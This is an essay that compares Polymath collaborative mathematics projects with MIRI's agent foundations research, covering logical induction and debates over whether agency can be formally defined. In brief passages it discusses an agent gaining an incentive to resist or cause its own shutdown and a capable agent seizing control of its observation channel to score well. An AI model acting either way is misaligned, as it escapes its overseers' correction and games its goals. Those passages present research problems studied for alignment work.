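Polymath5 worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. Given such a sequence, one can choose a step length d and add up the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, stopping at any point. Paul Erdős asked whether, for every sequence, the total can be made as far from zero as one likes by choosing d and the stopping point.

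The eleven-term sequence + − − + − + + − − + + keeps every total between −1 and +1, but it can't be extended. The twelfth term would have to be −1 to keep the sum of all the terms in that range, and +1 to keep the sum of every third term in it. No other sequence of twelve terms works either. If the totals may range from −2 to +2, sequences can be much longer. Participants in Polymath5 found one with 1,124 terms, and Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa later used a computer to prove that the maximum is 1,160.

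Gowers's readers were interested in the problem and chose it in polls from nine possible projects he had listed, according to The polymath blog. The participants' most useful result concerned *completely multiplicative* sequences, in which the term at position mn is the product of the terms at positions m and n. In such a sequence, the total for steps of length d is the ordinary total multiplied by the term at position d, so d does not affect whether the totals stay bounded. The participants showed that if any sequence kept its totals bounded, there would also have to be a random completely multiplicative sequence, whose terms could be any complex numbers of size 1, with ordinary totals that stayed bounded on average. Ruling out such a random sequence would therefore solve the problem. The group could not do it, and activity had ceased by the end of 2012, according to the Polymath wiki.

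The missing tool came from outside the project early in 2015, when Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł proved a surprisingly strong theorem about the averages of multiplicative sequences over short stretches. Tao began working with them on its consequences. That September Uwe Stroinski suggested in a comment on Tao's blog that this work might be connected to the discrepancy problem. Tao soon had a proof, which starts from Polymath5's reduction and considers two cases. If the multiplicative sequence closely resembles one of a few highly regular patterns, a direct calculation shows that its totals grow without limit. Otherwise, its nearby terms are almost uncorrelated, so its totals spread out much as they would in a random walk.

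Polymath5 thus produced a very good module that Tao was able to use almost three years after everyone had stopped working on the project. But the solution also needed a theorem that did not exist while the group was active, and better organisation could hardly have produced it.

### Tao's verdict on the stalled projects

In early 2014, about a year and a half before he solved the problem, Tao told Ball that projects which seemed to need "a genuinely new idea" had not been very successful. Participants tended to collect the known techniques, work out why each one failed, suggest a few speculative ideas and then get stuck. He thought Polymath worked best when a problem interested many mathematicians and had independent parts, many of them solvable with known techniques.

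Gil Kalai, who ran some of the projects, gave Ball a similar assessment. He said Polymath4 and Polymath7 had led to interesting results, and Polymath3 and Polymath5 to interesting approaches but nothing definite, while Polymath2, Polymath6 and Polymath9 "did not get much off the ground". Even Polymath4 fell well short of its aim. Its participants wanted a faster way to find large primes without relying on chance, but published a modest partial result.

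In Polymath9, which began in November 2013, Gowers proposed three statements that might lead to progress on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He would have been happy to settle just one. He was about to declare the project a failure when Pavel Pudlák, an expert outside the discussion, sent him a proof that one of the statements was true. Gowers had hoped it was false, and the proof seemed to close off the approach, but he said it was better to know the truth "than to waste time chasing a fantasy". Pudlák could answer the question only because Gowers had stated it precisely.

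Polymath12 was an attempt to prove Rota's basis conjecture. A basis of an n-dimensional space is a set of n vectors that generate the whole space. The conjecture is that if n bases form the rows of an n-by-n grid, one can always reorder the vectors within each row so that every column is also a basis. The participants proved that 2n − 2 bases, each with one vector from every row, are enough to cover the grid. The previous best figure was 2n. In October 2018, four mathematicians made much more progress on a related question, showing that there are always about n/2 such bases, no two of which share a vector. The previous guarantee was about n/log n. *Asymptotically-tight packing and covering with transversal bases in Rota's basis conjecture* (2025) improves both results, showing that about n bases are enough to cover the grid and that there are always almost n bases, no two of which share a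 vector.

Tao's explanation fits these cases, but it is partly circular. People conclude that a project needed a new idea because it stalled, and the ideas that made a project succeed look like known techniques in retrospect. Nobody knew in advance that Polymath1's participants could come up with all the ideas it needed in six weeks.

The starting dates are a less circular test. Polymath8 started three weeks after the Annals of Mathematics put Zhang's paper online, when hardly anyone had tried to improve his bound. Polymath16 started within days of Aubrey de Grey's breakthrough on colouring the plane, to simplify his proof. Both projects began with a new method that its inventor had not optimised. Polymath6 and Polymath10 also aimed to improve existing bounds, but other mathematicians had already spent decades on those, and both projects stalled. Tao told Ball that one advantage of Polymath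 was that it could respond quickly to events like Zhang's proof.

Tao's other condition was an active leader to organise the discussion and keep it productive. Without one, he said, the first burst of activity could fade quickly, and few people were willing or able to lead. By early 2014 he and Gowers had started all but two of the projects. But a project with a famous and capable leader can attract many participants and still stall for lack of an idea. Gowers started Polymath5, Polymath9 and Polymath11, none of which solved its problem.

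### Research problems and olympiad problems

*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, compares the research projects with the small projects on olympiad problems to examine the role of leaders. Both kinds involved difficult mathematics and similar rules, and dozens of people took part in both, but an olympiad problem is known to have a solution that a talented school pupil can find. The researchers collected the discussion comments linked from the wiki, each with its author's username and the time it was posted, to the minute.

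A smaller group of people dominated the research discussions. This fits Tao's view that such projects depend on a few leaders, but we can't tell from the comparison whether a dominant core causes success or is simply who remains when a problem becomes too hard for everyone else. *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice* (Pease, Martin and colleagues, 2020) contrasts Polymath's clear divisions of labour and authority with the relatively unstructured crowds on question-and-answer sites such as MathOverflow.

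Kloumann and colleagues also tested whether a computer could tell the two kinds of discussion apart. They gave it pairs of comments, one from each kind of project, so guessing would be right half the time. Using all the words, including strong clues to particular projects such as "primes" and "mines", it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. It was still right almost 90 per cent of the time when it ignored the topic and both comments had the same author and roughly the same length.

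How closely a comment matched the wording of the original post was the best sign that didn't depend on topic of whether it came from a research or an olympiad discussion. Kloumann and colleagues had thought research discussions might drift away from the original post, but they stayed closer to it than olympiad discussions did. A precise problem may have kept people focused, or they may just have had to keep repeating its technical terms.

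Recognising a breakthrough was harder. The researchers' programs identified comments that participants had marked as highlights clearly better than chance, and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics did. The text of a comment was a better predictor than the replies to it. If trained students do no better than a program at this, choosing which idea to pursue probably takes more expertise than keeping a thread organised.

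### Problems that divide and problems that do not

Tao preferred problems with independent parts, while Gowers had wanted one that did not naturally split into a vast number of subtasks, but they were addressing different questions. Gowers was contrasting Polymath with distributed computing projects, whose participants don't have to discuss anything, and wanted to know whether conversation could help people find a single argument. Five years later, Tao was describing which conversations had kept going.

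Polymath8 satisfied both conditions because it had five parts rather than thousands. The participants discovered some of the divisions only by reading Zhang's paper together. Within each part, a few people exchanged half-formed ideas, much as Gowers had imagined, and passed a number or a theorem to the next group. Sutherland observed that when one part slowed down, another could speed up.

The Equational Theories Project, which Tao started in September 2024, is the most divisible case. Its participants took 4,694 simple laws that an operation combining two elements might obey and asked, for each ordered pair, whether the first law implies the second. For example, the law that order does not matter does not imply the law that grouping does not matter. Averaging obeys the first law but not the second, since averaging 0 with 0 and then with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0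 and 4 gives 1. There are 22,028,942 such questions, and each needs only a proof or a counterexample. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes how the participants settled them all. Automated methods settled the great majority, which left people free to invent new constructions for the hard cases. Everyone wrote their results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, so contributors did not have to trust or even know one another. This arrangement is very efficient once someone has written down all the questions, which people working on a conceptual problem have not yet managed to do.

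### Where the problems stand in late 2026

AI has now settled the problem of Polymath3, which concerned the diameter of polytopes, many-dimensional relatives of the cube. The diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between a polytope's two most distant corners, which is three for a cube. Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that it is never more than the number of faces minus the dimension, which for a cube is 6 − 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 43 dimensions, with 86 faces and a diameter of at least 44. Polymath3 concerned a much weaker version, in which the diameter only has to stay below some fixed power of the number of faces and the dimension. *A Curved-Path Refinement of the Kalai–Kleitman Diameter Bound* (2026) still described this version as open in September. *Non-realizability of 4091 topological prismatoids* (Chen and Wiebe, 2026) reports that OpenAI had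 disproved it by November. Anyone in Polymath3 who tried to prove the conjecture was therefore trying to prove something false, a risk the participants in Polymath1 did not face.

Polymath16 worked on the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. De Grey showed in 2018 that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. The effort to simplify his example led to a network of 509 points in 2020, and *From two heptagrams to a 449-vertex 5-chromatic unit-distance graph* (2026) reduces this to 449. *Coloring Monomial Cayley Graphs* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof, released on 6 October 2026, that five colours are not enough either, so the answer is six or seven. The proof does not construct a finite network that needs six colours, so a crowd has no new example to simplify.

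Polymath11 concerned families of sets that are closed under union, meaning that the union of any two sets in the family is also in the family. Péter Frankl conjectured that some element always belongs to at least half of the sets. In the family {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, for instance, the number 1 belongs to two of the three sets. *Entropy methods in combinatorics* (2026) explains how Justin Gilmer used ideas from information theory, almost six years after the project ended, to prove that some element belongs to at least 1 per cent of the sets. Others quickly raised this to about 38 per cent. *Beyond Liu's 0.382709 threshold for the union-closed sets conjecture* (2026) is an attempt to get past 38.27 per cent, still well short of half. The project's old discussion remains useful. *The weighted union-set conjecture is false* (2026), for example, cites comments posted on Gowers's blog in February 2016.

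Participants in Polymath10 tried to improve a bound on how many sets there can be before three or more of them must form a "sunflower", in which every two sets overlap in the same elements. Ryan Alweiss, Shachar Lovett, Kewen Wu and Jiapeng Zhang greatly improved the bound in 2019. *Bounded VC-dimension implies the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture* (2026) proves the full sunflower conjecture for families of sets whose complexity is limited in a particular way. *Proof of the Erdős-Szemerédi sunflower conjecture* (2026) proves a related, weaker conjecture.

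Gilmer worked alone, Tao completed the discrepancy proof alone, and the big advances on sunflowers and Rota's conjecture each came from teams of four. This is weak evidence that individuals and small teams succeed where crowds fail. Most mathematicians work alone or in small teams, so most breakthroughs would come from them even if crowds were just as effective. It is more telling that these advances generally came years after the projects had lost momentum, and used ideas that the projects had not found.

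Polymath15 lowered the best known upper bound on the de Bruijn–Newman constant Λ from one half to 0.22. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when Λ is at most zero, and Brad Rodgers and Tao proved in January 2018 that Λ is at least zero. When the project began, Kalai wrote on The polymath blog that nobody considered a proof of the hypothesis a realistic outcome.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Λ is therefore exactly zero, which supersedes Polymath15's bound. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a traditional paper. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code within a day,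 and several independent programs had accepted the proof. Sutherland, formerly of Polymath8, also checked the proof and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 of its files compiled without errors.

Mathematicians used to check a proof mainly by reading it, so they came to understand it in the process. Strangers could establish in a day that Alpöge's proof was correct without learning why. The participants in Polymath8, by contrast, set out both to understand Zhang's argument and to improve his bound. If AI systems keep producing proofs like Alpöge's, explaining them may become a better use of an open group than competing to find them.

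### Adding AI agents to Polymath

In *Polymath News and AI* (April 2026), Kalai announced plans to run some Polymath projects with AI agents. He is working with Nissan Hajaj of Google Research, who proposed the idea, and the physicist Ido Kaminer. *Polymath Plus AI* (Hajaj and Kaminer 2026, written with Kalai) includes a standard prompt for the agents. Each agent receives the problem and a link to the discussion so far, and is asked for a comment, preferably no longer than three or four paragraphs. It can offer a new idea, respond to an earlier comment, give a proof or counterexample, or run a computer experiment. These instructions are close to Gowers's original rules for human participants.

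At first, organisers will set up each pilot project by hand and agents will post in the comments. Later, agents could connect through a software interface. Hajaj also imagines a partly automated site where AI systems moderate and review contributions, but the blog experiments will not include this.

Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus* is a separate project despite the similar name. Its team, which includes Gowers and Jason Dyer, the teacher who took part in Polymath1, plans to use AI to manage discussions, contribute ideas and verify proofs. Managing discussions may be the most valuable use for Polymath itself, because willing hosts have always been scarce. After Polymath1, Gowers remarked that just keeping up with the comments had taken a substantial commitment. AI agents could reduce that burden by summarising threads, but they could easily increase it if they also post ideas.

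In an interview that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao imagines what he calls "big mathematics", in which people in large, decentralised collaborations take the creative parts of a problem and AI does most of the technical work. This assumes that people will keep doing the creative parts. The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a reason to doubt that, since an AI system solved the kind of problem on which Polymath had got stuck.

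### Features of the projects that worked

Ranked by how well they separate the projects that finished from those that stalled, the main features are:

1. Known methods with room for improvement. Polymath8 and Polymath16 each followed a fresh breakthrough that nobody had yet optimised, whereas Polymath5 and Polymath11 lacked ideas that arrived years later. The difficulty is that people can often recognise this feature only afterwards.
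2. Partial progress that everyone can see. The participants in Polymath8 could watch the gap fall, those in Polymath15 had an upper bound on Λ, and those in Polymath16 could count points. But Polymath6 and Polymath10 also had bounds to improve, so a score is not much use when nobody knows how to change it.
3. An active host with good mathematical judgement. Tao coordinated Polymath8 from beginning to end, and Kloumann and colleagues found that a few people dominated research discussions. Gowers's stalled projects show that a good host is not enough.
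4. Parts that people can work on separately. These mattered greatly in Polymath8 and were essential to the Equational Theories Project. The main proof in Polymath1 had little of this structure, so a project can succeed without it.
5. Participants with different skills and enough shared background to use one another's results. Polymath8 benefited from specialists in both computing and number theory. The evidence is weaker here because the stalled projects could draw on much the same people.
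6. A clear target and checkable steps. Almost every project had both, including Polymath5, Polymath11 and Polymath12. (Polymath2, with its question about "explicitly defined" spaces, is a possible exception.) They rank last only because there are almost no projects without them to compare. They may well be necessary, but they did not stop a project from stalling.

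## Whether agent foundations has clear targets

Almost every numbered Polymath project began with a statement to prove or a number to improve, whereas researchers in agent foundations often start with a word, such as "agent" or "counterfactual", and try to work out what it should mean.

Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists six characteristics of a well-structured problem. The first is "a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution", together with a mechanical process for applying it. Someone looking for a proof in formal logic has both if they have a program that checks proofs. An architect designing an original house has neither at the start, and may consider anything from a geodesic dome to an A-frame before knowing the criteria for judging the finished design.

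Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague. Chess has a best move in principle, but a program with limited time has to choose the move with the highest rough score, which may not be the one that wins. He concluded that problems become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver, and that much of the effort goes into this preparation. But he rejected the idea that preparation is all the real work. He and Allen Newell argued that if it were, people given several tasks of the same kind would find only the first one difficult. Polymath1 supports his view, since Gowers could state the theorem in a paragraph and the proof still took weeks.

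Targets in agent foundations come in three kinds:

- A fixed proposition, which somebody has written down for others to prove or disprove. The density Hales–Jewett theorem was one.
- A fixed list of desiderata, which others can use to check a proposed definition or algorithm item by item. Such a list may be contradictory, or so weak that something useless satisfies it.
- An informal notion that people can illustrate with examples, although nobody has said what would make a definition of it correct.

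A fixed proposition meets Simon's criterion, and so does a fixed list if every item on it is precise. An informal notion does not.

### Polymath2 and "explicitly defined" spaces

Of the Polymath projects, Polymath2 most resembles an agent foundations problem, because its question contained an undefined term. It was about *Banach spaces*, which are spaces of vectors (often infinite sequences of numbers) with a *norm*, a rule that gives each vector a length. In the space ℓ1, the length of a sequence is the sum of the sizes of its entries. In ℓ2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares, and other powers p give other spaces ℓp. In c0, whose sequences tend to zero, the length is the size of the largest entry. By the 1960s mathematicians were asking whether every infinite-dimensional Banach space contains a copy of one of these spaces. In the 1970s Boris Tsirelson constructed a Banach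 space that contains none of them.

In the version of Tsirelson's space that mathematicians now use, the length of a sequence is computed in stages. It starts as the size of the largest entry. At each stage, one may cut the sequence into consecutive pieces and add up their current lengths, but the number of pieces can't exceed the position of the first entry they include. If half this total exceeds the current length, it becomes the new length. For example, the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, followed by zeros, starts with length 1. Its first 1 is in third place, so it can be cut into three pieces of length 1, and half their total is 1.5. The norm is the limit of these lengths, and the equation that describes it has the norm on both sides.

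Analysts call such a norm implicitly defined. In his note *A metamathematical question in Banach space theory*, Gowers observed that nobody had found spaces as strange as Tsirelson's without using Tsirelson's indirect approach. He therefore challenged readers to define "explicit definition" so that it covered all the down-to-earth spaces, of which he named seven families, and then to prove that every explicitly defined space contains c0 or some ℓp. In *Banach spaces*, Chow (2009) told a mailing list of logicians about the question and passed on the intuition that the badly behaved spaces have norms that are hard to compute.

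Polymath2 began on 17 February 2009, and somebody tried to relaunch it through the Polymath1 wiki in June 2010, but the wiki records no result. The missing definition may have been the reason, but the project also started about two weeks after Polymath1, when Gowers and many likely participants were busy with density Hales–Jewett. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that a crowd cannot work on a definition.

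Specialists had more success later. Edward Odell, who may have been the first to pose the question, had left it to logicians to formulate precisely. In *On the Undefinability of Tsirelson's Space and Its Descendants*, Casazza and Iovino (2018) counted a space as explicitly definable if formulas in a given logic could describe it in terms of other spaces without mentioning the space itself. They proved that in a compact logic, Tsirelson's space is not explicitly definable from the classical ones. Roughly, a logic is compact if a set of statements can all be true together whenever every finite part of it can be. If a compact logic also has the basic connectives, any space explicitly definable from spaces containing ℓp or c0 must itself contain one of them.

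The result depends on the choice of logic. *On the undefinability of pathological Banach spaces* (2024) gives the extreme example of a logic that makes Tsirelson's space trivially definable by including a formula that means "is Tsirelson's space". Ordinary set theory can define the space too. A good definition of "definable" therefore has to exclude some precise descriptions, and mathematicians have to decide which ones Gowers would have wanted to exclude.

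They have not settled on one answer. *Model Theory for Cp-theorists* (2020) recommends continuous logics as the natural candidates because they allow for the approximations that analysts use. *ℵ0-categorical Banach spaces contain ℓp or c0* (2016) defines a definable norm differently and proves that every space with such a norm contains ℓp or c0. *Cp-Theory for Model Theorists* (2021) reports mistakes in an earlier paper on the question, whose authors corrected them and now assert their results only for compact logics. The 2024 paper proves undefinability under weaker conditions on the logic, but does not claim a final answer to what it calls Gowers's "rather vague question".

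Once somebody proposed a definition, others could prove theorems about it and find errors in the proofs. They still had to judge whether the definition captured what Gowers meant, but this was easier because he had named examples it must include and a theorem it ought to make true. Agent foundations could borrow this method. For instance, a definition of agent-like structure should include a chess program that searches ahead and exclude one that looks up its moves in a table.

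### The problems on MIRI's agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out MIRI's research programme. They named fourteen technical problems and one philosophical problem, and none of the fourteen is a request to prove a stated theorem. Judged by Simon's criterion, a selection of them looks like this:

| Problem | What Soares and Fallenstein wanted | Target in 2014 |
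|---|---|---|
| Naturalised induction | A formal statement of the prediction problem facing an agent that is part of its environment | Informal notion |
| Logical counterfactuals | An account of what would follow if a deterministic program chose differently | Informal notion |
| Corrigibility | A kind of reasoning that reflects the agent's own possible flaws | Informal notion |
| Domesticity | A way to give an agent an incentive to have little impact | Informal notion |
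| Logical priors | Satisfactory starting probabilities for logical sentences, which a limited reasoner can approximate | Incomplete list of desiderata |
| Utility indifference | Preferences that switch on demand, with no incentive to cause or prevent the switch | Short list of desiderata |

Naturalised induction is an example of an informal target. Ray Solomonoff had already formalised a simpler problem, in which a predictor sees one bit at a time and must guess the next. The predictor considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. This formalisation is precise, but it assumes the predictor is separate from the world except for the channel through which the bits arrive. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it is predicting. Soares and Fallenstein therefore asked which environments contain a given agent, what "simpler" means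 for those environments, and how to score the agent. Answering these questions would define a problem that other people could try to solve.

Counterfactuals are harder to program than they look. Suppose a deterministic program plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. To choose, the program has to consider what would happen if it cooperated. Its copy would cooperate too, although neither can physically affect the other. A program using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's action as fixed and therefore defects. A better theory would need a definition of what counts as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein asked what should happen if the opponent ran the same algorithm in another programming language, or did the same thing only 98 per cent of the time.

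Researchers could work precisely on parts of these problems. The agenda mentions programs that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma based on what they can prove about their opponent. Utility indifference has something close to Simon's criterion, because researchers can check whether a proposed set of preferences gives an agent a reason to press its own shutdown button or to stop others from pressing it. Stuart Armstrong had a partial solution, but Soares and Fallenstein did not consider it fully satisfactory.

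MIRI explained in 2015 that it looked for such problems by asking what its researchers would still be unable to do if the challenge were much simpler. One example was programming a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with diamond. With unlimited computing power, the machine could test every possible program as a hypothesis about the world and keep those that fit its observations. But each hypothesis would be a black box that predicted sensor readings, with nothing inside it labelled as carbon atoms. And if the machine later discovered quantum mechanics, it would have to keep the same goal while its description of atoms changed. Unlimited computing power would therefore leave part of the problem unsolved, and MIRI wanted to find the concepts that were missing.

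MIRI used chess as a precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could in principle play perfectly, by searching a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were approximating. MIRI acknowledged that before a field reaches that stage, "we may not be able to tell when we're making progress."

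Making a problem precise can also leave out what mattered. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* places each part of the problem on a spectrum with those three stages. For example, philosophers argued for centuries about how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data alone can sometimes reveal causes, and engineers then wrote software to find them. But the essay warns that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out" than at turning mathematics into engineering. Its example is Solomonoff's theory, which some sophisticated thinkers had taken for a complete solution to the problem of induction.

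Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence has a similar gap. It scores an agent by the reward it receives through its observations across many environments. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a very capable agent could score well by seizing control of its observation channel instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A crowd with this target would have had a definite criterion but could have made measurable progress towards the wrong thing. Polymath8 did not run this risk, because its participants wanted to reduce the same quantity they were measuring, the bound on gaps between primes.

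In 2018 Garrabrant and his MIRI colleague Abram Demski collected many of these problems in a series of illustrated posts called *Embedded Agency*. They contrasted Alexei, who plays a video game from the outside, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. Alexei can model the whole game in his head, and the game cannot alter his brain. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same materials. Demski and Garrabrant asked how she could make decisions, model the world, build a more capable successor that she could trust, and keep her own parts from working against her.

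In one of their puzzles, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent knows its own program and looks for proofs about what it would get by taking each bill. It may find a proof that if it took the ten, it would get nothing. It then takes the five, which makes the statement true, because anything follows from a condition that is never met. The proof is valid, but the agent has chosen badly. Everyone agrees that it should take the ten, so the puzzle is a useful test for proposed theories of counterfactuals. A theory that passes could still fail on other problems, and nobody has a complete list of such tests.

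The problems also depend on one another. Soares and Fallenstein thought researchers would need a theory of logical uncertainty before they could formalise naturalised induction or produce a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals. A host could give the three problems to different groups, but one group's answer might change what the others should look for.

### Logical induction

MIRI made more progress on logical uncertainty than on any other part of the agenda. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of what it believes. On that assumption, someone who knows the definition of π also knows its trillionth digit. Real reasoners have to guess until they have time to calculate, and a theory of logical uncertainty would describe how to guess well.

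In 2014 researchers knew some of the properties they wanted such a theory to have. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, at least once the reasoner has thought for long enough, and a computer should be able to approximate the probabilities. Other desirable properties turned out to conflict. Hutter and three colleagues had defined an attractive set of starting probabilities, or prior, but Will Sawin and Demski proved that no computer could approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it was "not yet clear which properties are desirable in a logical prior", or which were possible.

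Some smaller targets were clear. In 2015 Garrabrant and several colleagues proposed a test based on Benford's law, which says that in many lists of numbers about 30.1 per cent begin with a 1. The test uses a sequence of numbers that are far too large to calculate but whose first digits seem to follow the law. A good reasoner should eventually assign a probability of about 30.1 per cent to the claim that such a number begins with a 1. They found an algorithm that did this. Another group could have worked on the same test, and everyone would have known whether that group had succeeded.

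Garrabrant and four colleagues published the more general theory, *Logical Induction*, in 2016. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 40 cents means a probability of 40 per cent. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a separate process keeps publishing proofs. *Traders* are programs that decide each day which shares to buy and sell. They must be efficient, meaning that their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

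Many statements remain unproved for a long time. In the meantime, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every way of labelling statements true or false that is logically consistent with what has been proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if, across all days and all such labellings, its possible gains have no upper limit but its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

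Suppose the reasoner prices "the trillionth digit of π is odd" at 40 cents and "the trillionth digit of π is not odd" at 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 90 cents. Exactly one of them pays a dollar, so the trader makes 10 cents whatever the digit is. If the reasoner made a similar mistake every day about a new digit, the trader would be 100 dollars ahead after a thousand days, with no risk. The criterion rules this out, so the sum of the two prices must approach a dollar for later digits.

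The criterion also forces the reasoner to learn from statistics. Suppose its price for "the nth digit of π is a 7" stays at 30 cents for every large n. A trader who sells a share in each of 100 such claims collects 30 dollars and, if about ten of the digits are 7s, pays out only about ten. The trader limits its possible losses by waiting for some of these digits to be calculated before it sells many more shares. It can repeat this forever, so the reasoner must eventually lower its price to about ten cents, unless some fast program could predict the digits. In that case, a trader could use the program, and the reasoner would have to learn the pattern too.

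Many other properties follow from the same condition. The prices settle down over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of logic and probability. The reasoner learns roughly what its own prices are, and learns to trust its future prices more than its present ones. It can even handle a statement such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". That statement is true if its price is below 50 cents and false otherwise, so no price is exactly right, but over time the price approaches 50 cents.

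Garrabrant and colleagues also had to show that a logical inductor exists. Their algorithm combines efficient traders into a single firm, with limits on how much each can lose, and then looks for prices at which the firm cannot profit. For a single statement, such a price always exists because traders must respond smoothly to small changes in price. If the firm would buy at every price, the reasoner can charge a full dollar, and the share can never pay more than it cost. If the firm would sell at every price, the reasoner can set the price at zero. Otherwise, there is a price in between at which the firm would neither buy nor sell. For many statements at once, a fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist.

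The Benford test and some of the desiderata existed as targets before the solution, but the criterion itself did not. Nobody in 2014 could have posted "find prices that no efficient trader can exploit" as the problem, because thinking of that condition was a large part of the solution. Researchers came to value it afterwards because so many properties they already wanted followed from it. The 2016 paper also lists desiderata that its algorithm does not satisfy, including being fast enough to use.

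Even a successful criterion can miss part of the informal notion. The logical induction criterion limits only what traders can gain in the long run, so it does not restrict the prices on any particular day or guarantee good guesses in the short term. If someone replaced a logical inductor's first million days of prices with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days.

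After 2016, anyone who knew enough mathematics could prove new theorems about logical inductors, and strangers could check them. Some conjectures about natural latents, another attempt to define a concept the field needs, are also precise enough to be worked on this way. A crowd could have helped with the Benford test before 2016 and with the consequences of the logical induction criterion afterwards. It is much less certain that a crowd could have found the criterion, although a larger group might have produced more candidates for Garrabrant and his colleagues to compare.

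### Altair's comparison with computability

Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, argues in *Agent foundations* (2025) that the field as a whole is still at this stage. He describes it as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Unlike pure mathematicians, its researchers want to understand something real, but he can hardly think of an experiment that would help him. He spends his time reading mathematics books and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He argues that agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, so he can study it without examining any particular machine. But researchers are not yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones to study.

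Altair compares agent foundations to the theory of computation. Once people had a good definition of computing, they could prove important results without checking them against physical machines. He doubts that Archimedes could have worked out the theory, because the idea of a computing machine would not have occurred to him. But he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have done so without first inventing the transistor, if they had needed the theory to save the world. In his view, agent foundations researchers are in a similar position, because they have plenty of experience of agents but lack understanding of the information they already have.

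In a published dialogue, Alex Altair and Elizabeth discuss how such a field finds its definitions. Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians shared an intuition of an "effective method", a calculation that a person could actually carry out, and proposed several formal definitions of it. Then Alan Turing described an idealised machine that follows instructions, and others found it compelling. Over the next few years, they proved that the rival definitions were either equivalent to his or covered only part of what his machines could do. Altair expects agent foundations to acquire a paradigm in the same way, when somebody publishes a framework and readers respond, "Oh yeah, they nailed it."

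On this account, the community has no criterion in advance but recognises the answer when it sees it. The history of computability gives a reason to trust that recognition. When several people start from different ideas and arrive at equivalent definitions, they have probably found something that does not depend on one person's taste. Neither logical induction nor any definition of an agent has this kind of support so far.

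Turing also had a clearer target than Altair's essay suggests. Altair writes that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. A commenter who had read Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing recalled that he developed the theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics. David Hilbert had asked for a method to decide whether any given statement of formal logic is provable. Turing showed that no such method exists, which required him to define exactly what a method is. Hilbert's question provided a test for the definition, much as Gowers's proposed theorem did in Polymath2. The conjecture about agent-like behaviour and structure could provide a similar test in agent foundations once somebody has defined its terms.

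The longest reply to Altair's essay raised two objections. The first was that computation may be almost unique in having a neat definition. People have an intuitive grasp of many things they have never managed to formalise, and the commenter thought Altair had assumed that agents could be formalised as computation was. The second was a selection effect, in which everybody hears about the abstract mathematics that later became useful and the far larger amount that did not is forgotten.

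Another commenter answered with a list of concepts that came largely from thinking, including Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's account of simultaneity, and information theory. The commenter added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a low success rate may be acceptable if the successes are valuable enough. The first commenter replied that those ideas had survived because scientists later tested them against observations, corrected them, and threw some away. Like the commenter's list, MIRI's list of precedents, which includes Turing, Andrey Kolmogorov's foundations for probability, and Shannon on chess, contains only successes. These precedents show that an important but vague concept can have a good definition, but they give little evidence of how often this happens. Kolmogorov's example is also a reason not to expect quick results, because by MIRI's own account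 mathematicians and philosophers had been running into paradoxes about probability for hundreds of years before he succeeded.

The critic's other objection was that a theorem cannot show that its definition fits anything real. Mathematicians can prove many results about an idealised agent, but the systems people build may resemble it only partly. Humans behave like agents in some respects and not in others, so the critic asked which parts of a mind the theory covers. Altair had written that existing AI models did not display what he was trying to understand. The critic replied that a theory that does not apply to today's AI models or to humans might not apply to the first dangerous systems either.

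Altair answered that he had not meant "experiments" to cover all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world well enough. He does not yet have a theory that makes strong claims, but once he does, he will look for concrete ways to apply it. He had been working on the subject for a little over three years and would not be surprised if it took a few more.

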